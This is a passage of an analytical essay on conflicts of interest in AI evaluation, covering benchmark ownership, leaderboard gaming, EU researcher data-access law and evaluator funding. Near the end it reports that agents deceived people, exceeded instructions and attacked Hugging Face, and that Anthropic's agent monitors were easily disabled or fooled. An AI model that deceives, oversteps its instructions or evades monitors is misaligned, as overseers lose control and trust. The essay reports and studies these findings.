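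Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. They are right about trust, since readers in December 2024 didn't know that the company announcing the record owned the test. But the Tier 4 result suggests that a compromised arrangement can still produce a sound score, and outsiders could learn this only because Epoch had withheld some problems and reported the results on them separately.

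Epoch now runs FrontierMath more openly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the prompt, computing limits and code, and Epoch publishes transcripts for the 12 public problems. Epoch also states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and still has exclusive access to part of it. A grant from the charity Schmidt Sciences supports a separate collection of unsolved problems, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Epoch sells access to the programs that check answers to these problems, and promises every buyer the same terms.

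### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A user asks a question, two unnamed models answer, and the user chooses the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores. If models A and B have scores *a* and *b*, A should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions under disguised names and published a score only for the version they chose to release. From January to March 2025, it counted 27 such variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. It found none from academic laboratories.

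Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,200, and the measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each variant has about a 93.3% chance of scoring below 1,215. The chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so the best score will be above 1,215 about half the time. On average, the best score is 1,215.4, about 15 points above the true score.

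More generally, the expected gain is the standard deviation multiplied by a number that grows slowly with the number of variants. That number is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With the same random error, the expected gain from 27 equally good variants would be about 20 points.

An error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model, which they also entered, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

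Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected error. This is true, but a developer free to publish either score would have published the higher one, 1,069. Arena's stronger objection was that the authors had chosen the spread of scores in the paper's simulation, which put the gain from ten variants at about 100 points. Another passage in the paper gives a gain of only about 50 points for 20 variants. For ten variants to gain 100 points, the standard deviation of their scores would have to be about 65, far more than chance would produce with this many votes. The variants would have to differ in quality, so picking the best would partly be ordinary product development.

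Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. If a model has a 15-point lead from luck after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 fresh votes should roughly halve it, and 27,000 should reduce it to 1.5. But developers advertise their rank at launch, when the lead is largest. Arena promised to label scores "provisional" until a model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would not apply to the developer in the example, which tested exactly ten.

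Arena also denied favouring anyone. It said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Willison objected that Arena's first statements avoided the main issue, which was that companies could discard their bad scores. Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Permanent publication would fix the problem more directly than the limit, because readers could then allow for the number of attempts.

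Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. They then trained models with and without such data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, was 23.5% without it and 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mixture. Arena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish a similar gain among human voters. Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard's results correlate closely with the arena's, which makes some gain likely but leaves its size uncertain.

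The study had its own conflict of interest. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and they began investigating after the arena seemed to show their model too rarely. They disclosed this, and most of the votes they used were public, so a sceptic could check much of the analysis. But they had no access to the final scores of other companies' private variants, and nobody outside Arena and Meta could work out how much Meta had gained.

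Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation that differed substantially from the one it released, so the public couldn't use the model that had earned the rank. Arena began as an academic project but is now a company that sells evaluations to model developers. It therefore has another reason to keep the largest developers happy, and outsiders have another reason to want the discarded scores.

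### Where openness runs out

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which may then reproduce those answers instead of working them out. Epoch expects this to happen with FrontierMath Erdős. It plans to exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends, which will work as long as enough problems remain unsolved. For ordinary tests, ISED recommends withholding many questions, because developers can use published ones to generate similar practice material.

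A secret test avoids most of this, but readers then have to trust whoever keeps it. That is one of the concerns behind *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluators. Even an honest keeper may make mistakes that outsiders can't find. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems were faulty, but its June 2026 revision corrected or removed 42% of them. ISED suggests that impartial third parties, including government institutes, should hold such tests. That would stop developers from owning them, though a government institute has national interests.

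Tests of dangerous abilities can't be fully public either. A complete account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would help someone who wanted to build one. ISED advises evaluators to describe publicly how they made and validated such a test, but to give the details only to the developer and trusted institutions. Most readers therefore can't check these findings, which are among the most important for deciding whether to release a model.

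Repeating a test also costs money. Epoch spent roughly $20,000 on GPT-6 Astra's official run and more than $220,000 on all its attempts. A university group might afford the official run, but probably not the series of longer attempts that produced the other three solutions. Developers sometimes give researchers free computing credits, which make more replication possible but also make the researchers depend on the company whose claims they are checking.

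Even a well-funded outsider can usually test only what a company sells. Longpre and colleagues designed their safe harbour for released systems, so it wouldn't give anyone a right to examine a model before launch or to see internal company records, as some researchers want. How serious this limit is depends partly on how much access an audit needs, which researchers have studied. The limit mattered for o3, because the version that scored 25% in December 2024 differed from the one released to customers four months later.

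## The view that researchers need a legal right to company data

Customers who test a chatbot can see how it answers them, but the evidence of how it affects millions of other people is in the company's files. Companies sometimes let researchers use those files, but supporters of a legal right of access argue that a company free to refuse will also shape the research it allows. It can choose the researchers, steer them toward some questions and hand over only some of the data, all without paying anyone. The best evidence for this comes from social media, where researchers have depended on companies' permission for years.

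### The 2020 election studies

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics study how the two services affected that year's US presidential election. According to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, seventeen academics, led by Talia Stroud and Josh Tucker, helped choose the questions and design the studies, while Meta employees ran the analyses on raw user data. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stated that the company did not pay the academics. The academics had the final say over the papers' conclusions, according to *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*.

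With Meta's help, researchers ran experiments that no outsider could have run alone. One replaced the usual algorithmic feed with posts in chronological order. Another removed reshared content. The first papers, published in July 2023, found that such changes did not reduce political polarization during the election.

Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor, observed the project throughout. According to Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said they had "independence by permission", and argued that the project should not be a model for others. Meta held all the data and provided only certain kinds. It also influenced the order of the work. In *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner said that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish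 those papers first. That didn't change any result, but the first headlines suited a company facing calls for regulation. Meta would probably have pushed for different papers if it had wanted evidence of harm.

A dispute in 2024 exposed another problem. The experiment with time-ordered feeds ran from late September to late December 2020 and found that people who kept Facebook's algorithm saw less material from untrustworthy sources than people with time-ordered feeds. But after the election in early November, Meta made emergency changes to the algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues wrote in *Science* that Meta made 63 such changes, and estimated that the amount of misinformation users saw fell by at least 24%. For about half the experiment, therefore, people who kept the algorithm had seen unusually little misinformation. Readers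 could wrongly conclude that the algorithm normally protects people from it.

The researchers replied that the comparison was valid for the period it covered, and that they had warned in their paper that results might differ under other conditions. They were right about the comparison, because they had assigned people to the two feeds at random. But the critics were right that it can't show how the algorithm performs in ordinary times. Meta decided when to change the algorithm and had the only complete record of the changes. With a legal right to that record, any researcher could have checked how much each change mattered.

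### How Article 40 works

The European Union created such a right in Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services. It applies to "very large" platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

A researcher who wants non-public data must apply to a national regulator (a Digital Services Coordinator) for the status of "vetted researcher". *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the project. They must be able to keep the data secure, and must show that they need it and are asking for no more than the project requires. The project must help to understand systemic risks in the EU or assess measures against them, and applicants must promise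 to publish the results free of charge.

EU law defines a research organisation as a university or similar body that works on a non-profit basis, reinvests its profits in research or has a recognised public-interest mission. The definition excludes bodies that a company can influence enough to get preferential access to their results. Accenture is very unlikely to qualify, but a non-profit such as METR might, since applicants don't have to be based in the EU.

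The procedure comes from a supplementary law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025). It requires regulators to check that an application names the funder and gives the amount, nature and duration of the funding. It suggests that a signed declaration could be enough to show independence from commercial interests. Like AEF-1, it deals with funding mostly through disclosure. A developer's rival presumably could not sponsor a project, but a government or a charity with a strong view on AI could.

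The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides on researchers' applications. Researchers may apply through their own country's regulator, but it can only give an opinion. In 2025 the Irish regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Ireland collects a lot of tax from American technology companies, so its government has an interest of its own. The European Commission, which enforces the law against the companies, provides some protection against a lenient national regulator.

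If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researcher will get access. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator has another 15 days to decide, and the delegated regulation provides for mediation and advice from independent experts. Unlike Meta in 2020, the company can't choose the researcher or the question.

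Researchers still need to know what to ask for. Under the delegated regulation, companies should publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete. The catalogues were still superficial, according to media scholar Axel Bruns's summary of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). Researchers must also show that the data they request are necessary, which makes the problem worse. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that researchers who have been unable to get broad access may not know enough to say precisely which data they need.

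Article 40 has a separate route to public data, such as posts that anyone can read. This route is simpler and doesn't require researchers to belong to a university, but the company itself handles their applications. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), platforms can still choose which account types, formats and historical records to include. Bruns reported that X has rejected about three quarters of the applications it received, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. Such a large difference suggests that access still depends a lot on the company's attitude.

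### Requests and enforcement so far

The delegated regulation came into force on 29 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September they had not approved any, Weller said in the talk that Bruns summarised.

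In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying with a colleague for TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team, based at two Dutch universities, asked for public posts they couldn't otherwise collect reliably and for non-public records such as TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The Irish regulator took about 80 working days to reject the application, which failed five of the seven conditions.

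One failure was that the team had sent proof of employment in a language that was not official in Ireland. The regulator also wanted more explanation of the team's independence from commercial interests, stronger proof of data security and a better justification for the data requested. Goanta and Iamnitchi accepted much of the blame. They had treated the application like a request for a research grant, when it was a legal procedure that called for lawyers, security staff and data-protection officers. Large universities can provide that help more easily than small non-profits.

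Researchers must also spend time justifying their use of personal data as being in the public interest under the EU's data-protection rules, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes researchers who need data to win funding but need funding to get the data.

Strict vetting is reasonable because researchers may ask for sensitive information about people who never agreed to be studied. But 80 working days is sixteen weeks, and Larkfield, which has six weeks to launch, could release its model and replace it before a researcher received an answer.

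The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* explains that charging for access, particularly without a dedicated alternative for researchers, unlawfully restricts research. Companies also may not refuse applicants for public data only because they lack an institutional affiliation or live outside the EU. AliExpress, the online marketplace, made commitments to settle its case, and the Commission has opened several other proceedings.

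The right to non-public data has had no comparable test. In 2026, the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* noted that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request such data from a company. Nobody knows how hard a company would fight such a request, or how readily a regulator would accept a claim that the data contained trade secrets.

### What the law would reach at ChatGPT

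On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the services under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Act has no category for chatbots, so the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It appears to be the only stand-alone chatbot covered so far.

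AI features can also fall under the Act when they are part of a service it already covers. Google Search now shows AI-written summaries called AI Overviews, which may draw readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes the campaign group's request for Google's data on them. In April 2026 Italy's media regulator asked the Commission to assess the feature after a complaint from newspaper publishers (Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026)).

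ChatGPT's search function has about 159.1 million users in the EU, but many people use the chatbot without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the Commission has not settled whether OpenAI's duties under the Digital Services Act extend to ordinary chat. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include when it assesses the risks of its search engine. Even if the duties cover only search, researchers could study how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources.

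The answer affects whether researchers could investigate cases like OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which had done well in trials with users. The delegated regulation lists the results of such trials as an example of data that researchers may request, and the Act counts harm to mental well-being as a systemic risk. If the law covers chat, a vetted researcher could ask OpenAI for the results of a similar trial and check what the company knew before launch. But if it covers only search, OpenAI could reply that the trial is unrelated to the regulated service.

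OpenAI has also begun to sell advertising in ChatGPT in Europe. It will have to publish a repository of the advertisements and consider its advertising system in its risk assessments. The delegated regulation lists data on advertisement targeting and pricing among its examples of what researchers may request.

### The records AI reviewers need

Public data is much less useful for studying a chatbot than for studying a social network, because normally only one person sees a given answer from ChatGPT, while thousands can see the same Facebook post. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that researchers will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which leaves out almost all conversations.

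Researchers could use conversation logs to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice and who receives it. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and removing their names doesn't reliably protect them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Within days, reporters at The New York Times had identified one woman from her searches. Chatbot conversations are longer than searches and often more personal.

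A safer method is for researchers to run their programs on a secure system and export only totals. This protects users, but if the company operates the system, researchers have to trust the company to supply complete data and run the programs correctly. The academics worked with Meta in a similar way in 2020, but under a legal right to data, a regulator would have approved the research question.

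Reviewers also want records of incidents. Article 40 might give them access to complaints from ChatGPT's European users, but probably not to records of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing. The EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI require developers to report serious incidents to officials. Neither law gives researchers a right to read the reports, though California plans to publish anonymised summaries.

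Training records would help researchers find out whether a model had seen a test's answers in advance, or whether its developer had rewarded it for pleasing users. They are also the records a company can most plausibly defend as trade secrets. Anthropic cited confidentiality when it redacted METR's report on its research, and a company that received an Article 40 request could also cite confidentiality. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary is too general to show whether the data included a particular test.

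Finally, reviewers need to know which version of a model produced an answer. The dispute over Facebook's algorithm shows how an unnoticed change can mislead even careful researchers. A developer could publish a dated list of versions and settings with little effort and without revealing how it trained its models. But a right to data doesn't clearly require the company to keep old versions running.

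Article 40 also covers only research on systemic risks to the EU, such as harm to elections, public security or minors. A researcher who only wants to check an advertised test score doesn't qualify, and neither does one studying a model, even a dangerous one, that fewer than 45 million Europeans use. For such models, the AI Act gives powers to officials and the experts they appoint, but not to researchers in general.

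### What companies publish by choice

Developers do release some information about how people use their systems. In September 2025 OpenAI staff and the Harvard economist David Deming published a study of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. AI models sorted the messages so that no person had to read them. About 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to paid work and only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection, figures that nobody outside the company could have produced.

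The study left out users under 18, deleted conversations and people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their data. These were reasonable ways to protect privacy, but they mean the study provides no evidence about children, one of the groups regulators worry about most. Anthropic publishes similar data on the kinds of tasks people give Claude. Researchers can analyse this data in new ways, but they can't read the conversations to check how Anthropic sorted them.

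That matters most for rare harms. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people a week. If the method caught every real case but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, a true rate of only 0.05%, or 400,000 people, would produce almost the same estimate. Two thirds of the people flagged would then have been flagged by mistake. A method that missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could greatly change its figures. Outsiders would have to examine a sample of the conversations, including some that the company's method had not flagged, to determine how accurate the estimate is.

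Data that companies share voluntarily can also contain mistakes that go unnoticed for years. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, found the error by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook had published. The company apologised, but researchers had already based work on the incomplete data. A legal right to the data would let a second team request the same records and check them for mistakes, though it wouldn't prevent errors.

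Researchers can bypass the company by asking users for their conversations. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, offered people free access to ChatGPT's models if they agreed to let it publish what they wrote. It collected a million conversations, which other researchers can read in full. But people who accept such an offer may differ from ordinary users, and they may avoid the private subjects where a chatbot could do the most harm.

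The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, first proposed in 2021, would have let the National Science Foundation approve research projects and required platforms to supply the data, but Congress never passed it. Courts can sometimes force disclosure. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a federal judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, over its privacy objections. The newspaper's side could search them for copied articles, but researchers studying suicide or election misinformation had no right to see them.

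## The dispute over evaluators funded by charities

Without a legal right to a company's records, outsiders can examine a model closely only if its developer gives them access, and they still need funding. Several of the best-known evaluators rely mainly on donations. They argue that refusing developers' fees removes the main conflict of interest, because a developer can't threaten to withdraw money it never paid. Critics answer that much of the donated money comes from people who own or once owned shares in AI companies.

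### How the evaluators pay for their work

METR takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the companies that build the most capable models. Its supporters include foundations such as Pew and Packard, wealthy individuals, funds that pool donations, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the EU's AI Office. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of about $71 million over six months, so METR has little need for developers' fees.

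METR does accept free use of the companies' models. Developers charge for their models by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and METR says it receives "significant free tokens". Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's would be worth many millions of dollars if it sold them. METR can't test a model without access to it, so free access for testing is hardly a gift. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, and would otherwise have to pay for them.

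Transluce accepts donations from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, which METR would have refused. These donations made up 38% of Transluce's 2025 revenue. An employee who gives without conditions has no say over the findings and may give out of worry about their own employer, but much of that employee's wealth is probably in the employer's shares. Transluce's choice matters beyond Transluce because, according to its *Governance*, it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which issued AEF-1. Its work is also useful to the companies. Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* mentions that developers have used its systems to align models such as Claude 4.

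Apollo Research rejects the idea that an evaluator should work for free. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. The fee can't depend on the result, and Apollo refuses any other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

Apollo also began with charitable money, including the $2,178,700 recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation with outside investors, because it expected demand to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was also building tools to monitor AI agents, and would give priority to companies at the forefront of developing or using such agents. A developer could therefore buy these tools while Apollo was evaluating its models,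 and Apollo's published conflict-of-interest rules don't address that. Apollo has reserved some board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, takes both fees and donations. Under the policy in *We are committed to transparency*, it charges developers market rates where practical, so that its donors don't subsidise them, but limits this income to 10% of its revenue. Its concern about subsidies is also a fair criticism of METR, whose donors pay for work that a company worth more than a trillion dollars could afford to buy.

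The limit also covers charities that act on developers' behalf, but it can be hard to tell which charities do. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the AI Safety Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports that fund. Applying the limit here requires deciding whether the fund acts for the developers or only takes their money.

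The evaluators also treat their staff's conflicts of interest differently. Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. It promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. METR's test can cover marriages and friendships, which Apollo's published rule leaves out, but METR has to judge its own conflicts, and Apollo's rule is easier for an outsider to check.

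### Who pays for the evaluations that developers cite

*System cards* are the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, identified who carried out each evaluation cited in 75 system cards and traced the evaluators' funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves roughly two others per card. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

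The funding came largely from a small set of charities, companies and governments, and was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. For example, if ten evaluators each picked three funders at random from a list of thirty, each funder would support one evaluator on average, and the chance that at least one funder would support five or more would be less than 5%. A foundation that supported five of the ten would therefore be hard to explain by chance.

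Evaluators can be expected to share funders more often than chance would predict, because foundations specialise. A foundation with a programme on AI risk will support several AI evaluators, just as a cancer charity supports several cancer laboratories. The result therefore shows that many evaluators depend on the same few funders, but not that those funders want a particular finding.

The map can include only funding that evaluators or funders disclose, so it omits anonymous gifts and may list money that passes through an intermediary under the wrong name. Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, and that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, had funded that programme. A map that named only RAND as the source would understate how much of the field depends on Coefficient. If undisclosed money came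 from many unrelated donors, leaving it out could instead make the field's funding look more concentrated than it is.

Developers also choose which evaluations to cite, so the map would omit a critical study that no company mentioned in a system card, however good the study was. Counting evaluations also gives an automated test that takes an afternoon the same weight as an investigation that takes weeks.

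### Donors who own shares in AI companies

In Bak-Coleman's November 2026 summary of the pattern, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". Few people would accept that a non-profit between the oil companies and the evaluators had removed the companies' influence.

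The clearest case is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, also took part. Tallinn is the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR thanks both organisations for their support. FAR.AI lists five principal supporters for 2025, three of which are linked to Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt.

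METR's rule for donors looks odd given these facts. It bars an Anthropic engineer from giving $100 but doesn't mention an investor whose shares are worth billions. Anthropic similarly says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but this doesn't cover equity held by the evaluators' donors.

These ties will probably grow. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, and the founders' own pledges would be worth roughly $110 billion at the offering price. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of money for AI safety depends on the two listings. METR could refuse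 a gift from a founder who still works at Anthropic, but it would find it harder to decide whether to accept money from a foundation that the founder had funded but didn't run.

One reply is that some investors have given their shares away. These donors no longer get richer when the share price rises, but the foundations that received the shares do. The commentator Kevin Bass argues that this keeps evaluators dependent on Anthropic's success. Bass (2026) puts the Anthropic stake held by Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier.

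If that figure is right, a harsh report that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1% would cost the foundation $77 million. American foundations must give away roughly 5% of their assets each year, so it would have about $3.9 million less to give annually. An evaluator that received 2% of the foundation's grants would lose about $77,000 a year, a trivial incentive for an organisation that can raise $71 million in six months. A collapse of Anthropic would be far more serious for the whole field, but a single evaluation is unlikely to cause one.

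A donor's displeasure is a more plausible threat to an evaluator's independence than the share price, but it's hard to say what would displease Moskovitz, who has repeatedly said publicly that Anthropic and AI are advancing too fast. Such a donor might welcome an alarming report on Anthropic even if it lowered the value of the shares. The comparison with oil fails here, because oil investors seldom fear losing control of the product, as some AI investors do. The shares create a different problem when the evaluator is studying one of Anthropic's competitors. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, received $36 million from Coefficient, and the people behind that grant had a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

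Evaluators also reply that they have many funders. METR writes on its donation page that it stays independent by relying on "a wide range of independent donors", and some of them do look unconnected to AI, such as Pew, whose fortune came from oil, and Packard, whose fortune came from Hewlett-Packard. But the number of donors is less important than the size of the largest gift. An evaluator with ten donors still has to worry about one that provides 55% of its budget. METR's list of supporters doesn't give amounts. Having several donors also offers little protection if they all bought shares in the same company.

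### Staff who move between companies, foundations and evaluators

The organisations are connected by people as well as money. Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and led the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of the funds that support METR. A METR board member, Rajiv Dattani, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman gives both as examples of a small circle whose members keep reappearing in new roles.

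Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes Carlsmith's move from the foundation to the company to help design Claude's character. Carlsmith's former colleague Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a well-known forecast of AI progress at Open Philanthropy, now works at METR. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR, which shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff.

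These moves don't all create the same pressure. Someone who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason to please it. Someone who has left knows its weaknesses and may have left in anger, but may also still have friends or shares there. Selling the shares removes the financial interest but doesn't affect the friendships.

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating those developers' models. This argument has considerable merit. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts only a small number of specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies. Some suggested replacements show how few options there are. Elon Musk has proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, and a former adviser to President Trump called for the programmer John Carmack to step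 in.

The shortage of people with experience of training models is a better explanation for evaluators hiring from developers than for the same few people serving on several evaluators' boards or moving between evaluators and their funders. A board member needs judgment more than experience of training models, and plenty of people outside AI have good judgment. Recusal would help with the remaining conflicts of interest, though it is difficult for a small organisation. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and few of them work directly on evaluations.

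### Which risks get tested

Many of these donors and evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often ranks an AI catastrophe among the greatest dangers. METR studies whether developers might lose control of their systems, and Apollo looks for models that scheme against the people who run them. A critic can accept every result these groups publish and still object that people with the same outlook chose what to measure.

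Developers' reports do have gaps elsewhere. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports by developers and 248 evaluations by outsiders, and drew on interviews with developers. It found that developers' reporting on subjects such as bias, privacy, labour and environmental costs was sparse and often superficial, and that it was declining in some areas, including environmental impact.

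Blaming the charities for most of this would be unfair, since developers decide what to put in their own reports. Transluce has studied how models respond to users in mental distress, and it is reasonable for evaluators to specialise in what they know. The objection has more force when a company gives two or three outside teams access and calls the result independent scrutiny. If all of them tested only for loss of control or biological weapons risks, a clean result would not show whether the company's chatbot discriminates.

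### Whether evaluations lend companies legitimacy

Bak-Coleman asks whether the evaluators have "manufactured the appearance of independence". Gyges calls the plan to embed METR at Anthropic a fig leaf, because METR is tiny compared with the company, has no legal authority and can be told to leave. People who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI argue that testing reverses the burden of proof, because the public has to wait for an evaluator to find a danger when the developer should have to show that its work is safe.

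*Clarifying METR's auditing role* stated that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. But a company can use an evaluator's name in ways the evaluator didn't plan. In an October 2026 statement, Anthropic announced METR's access, recalled its own White House pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators, and said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions.

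This charge doesn't depend on who funds METR. A fully independent evaluator would give Anthropic even more credibility, which would be just as undeserved if the company ignored the evaluator's findings. The remedy would be a duty to act on those findings, which changing METR's donors would not create.

Evaluators can answer that lawmakers need evidence and trained people before they can write or enforce such a duty. METR's president testified to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, and Apollo's chief executive testified about deceptive AI. No one knows whether their work has made legislators more worried or more complacent.

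### Leniency or alarm

The critics also disagree about which way the bias runs. Gyges expects METR to be too easy on Anthropic, because METR's staff would be examining friends and could lose their access. Bass thinks the same network of donors spreads exaggerated fear of AI, partly by funding journalism. Bass argues that this fear draws attention to Anthropic's models and could lead to regulation that favours the company.

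Bass argues both that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic and that alarm about AI helps Anthropic. If reassuring and frightening reports both help the company, no report could count against the theory. Bass also overstates METR's dependence. METR doesn't list Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its named donors, and Gyges, a critic of METR, thinks it has mostly cut its ties to them. If the $10 million from RAND was part of the $71 million METR raised by August, it made up about 14% of that total.

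METR's findings don't fit either charge well. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher working inside Anthropic needed only modest effort to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR also found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. A lenient evaluator would have had good reason to play down these results.

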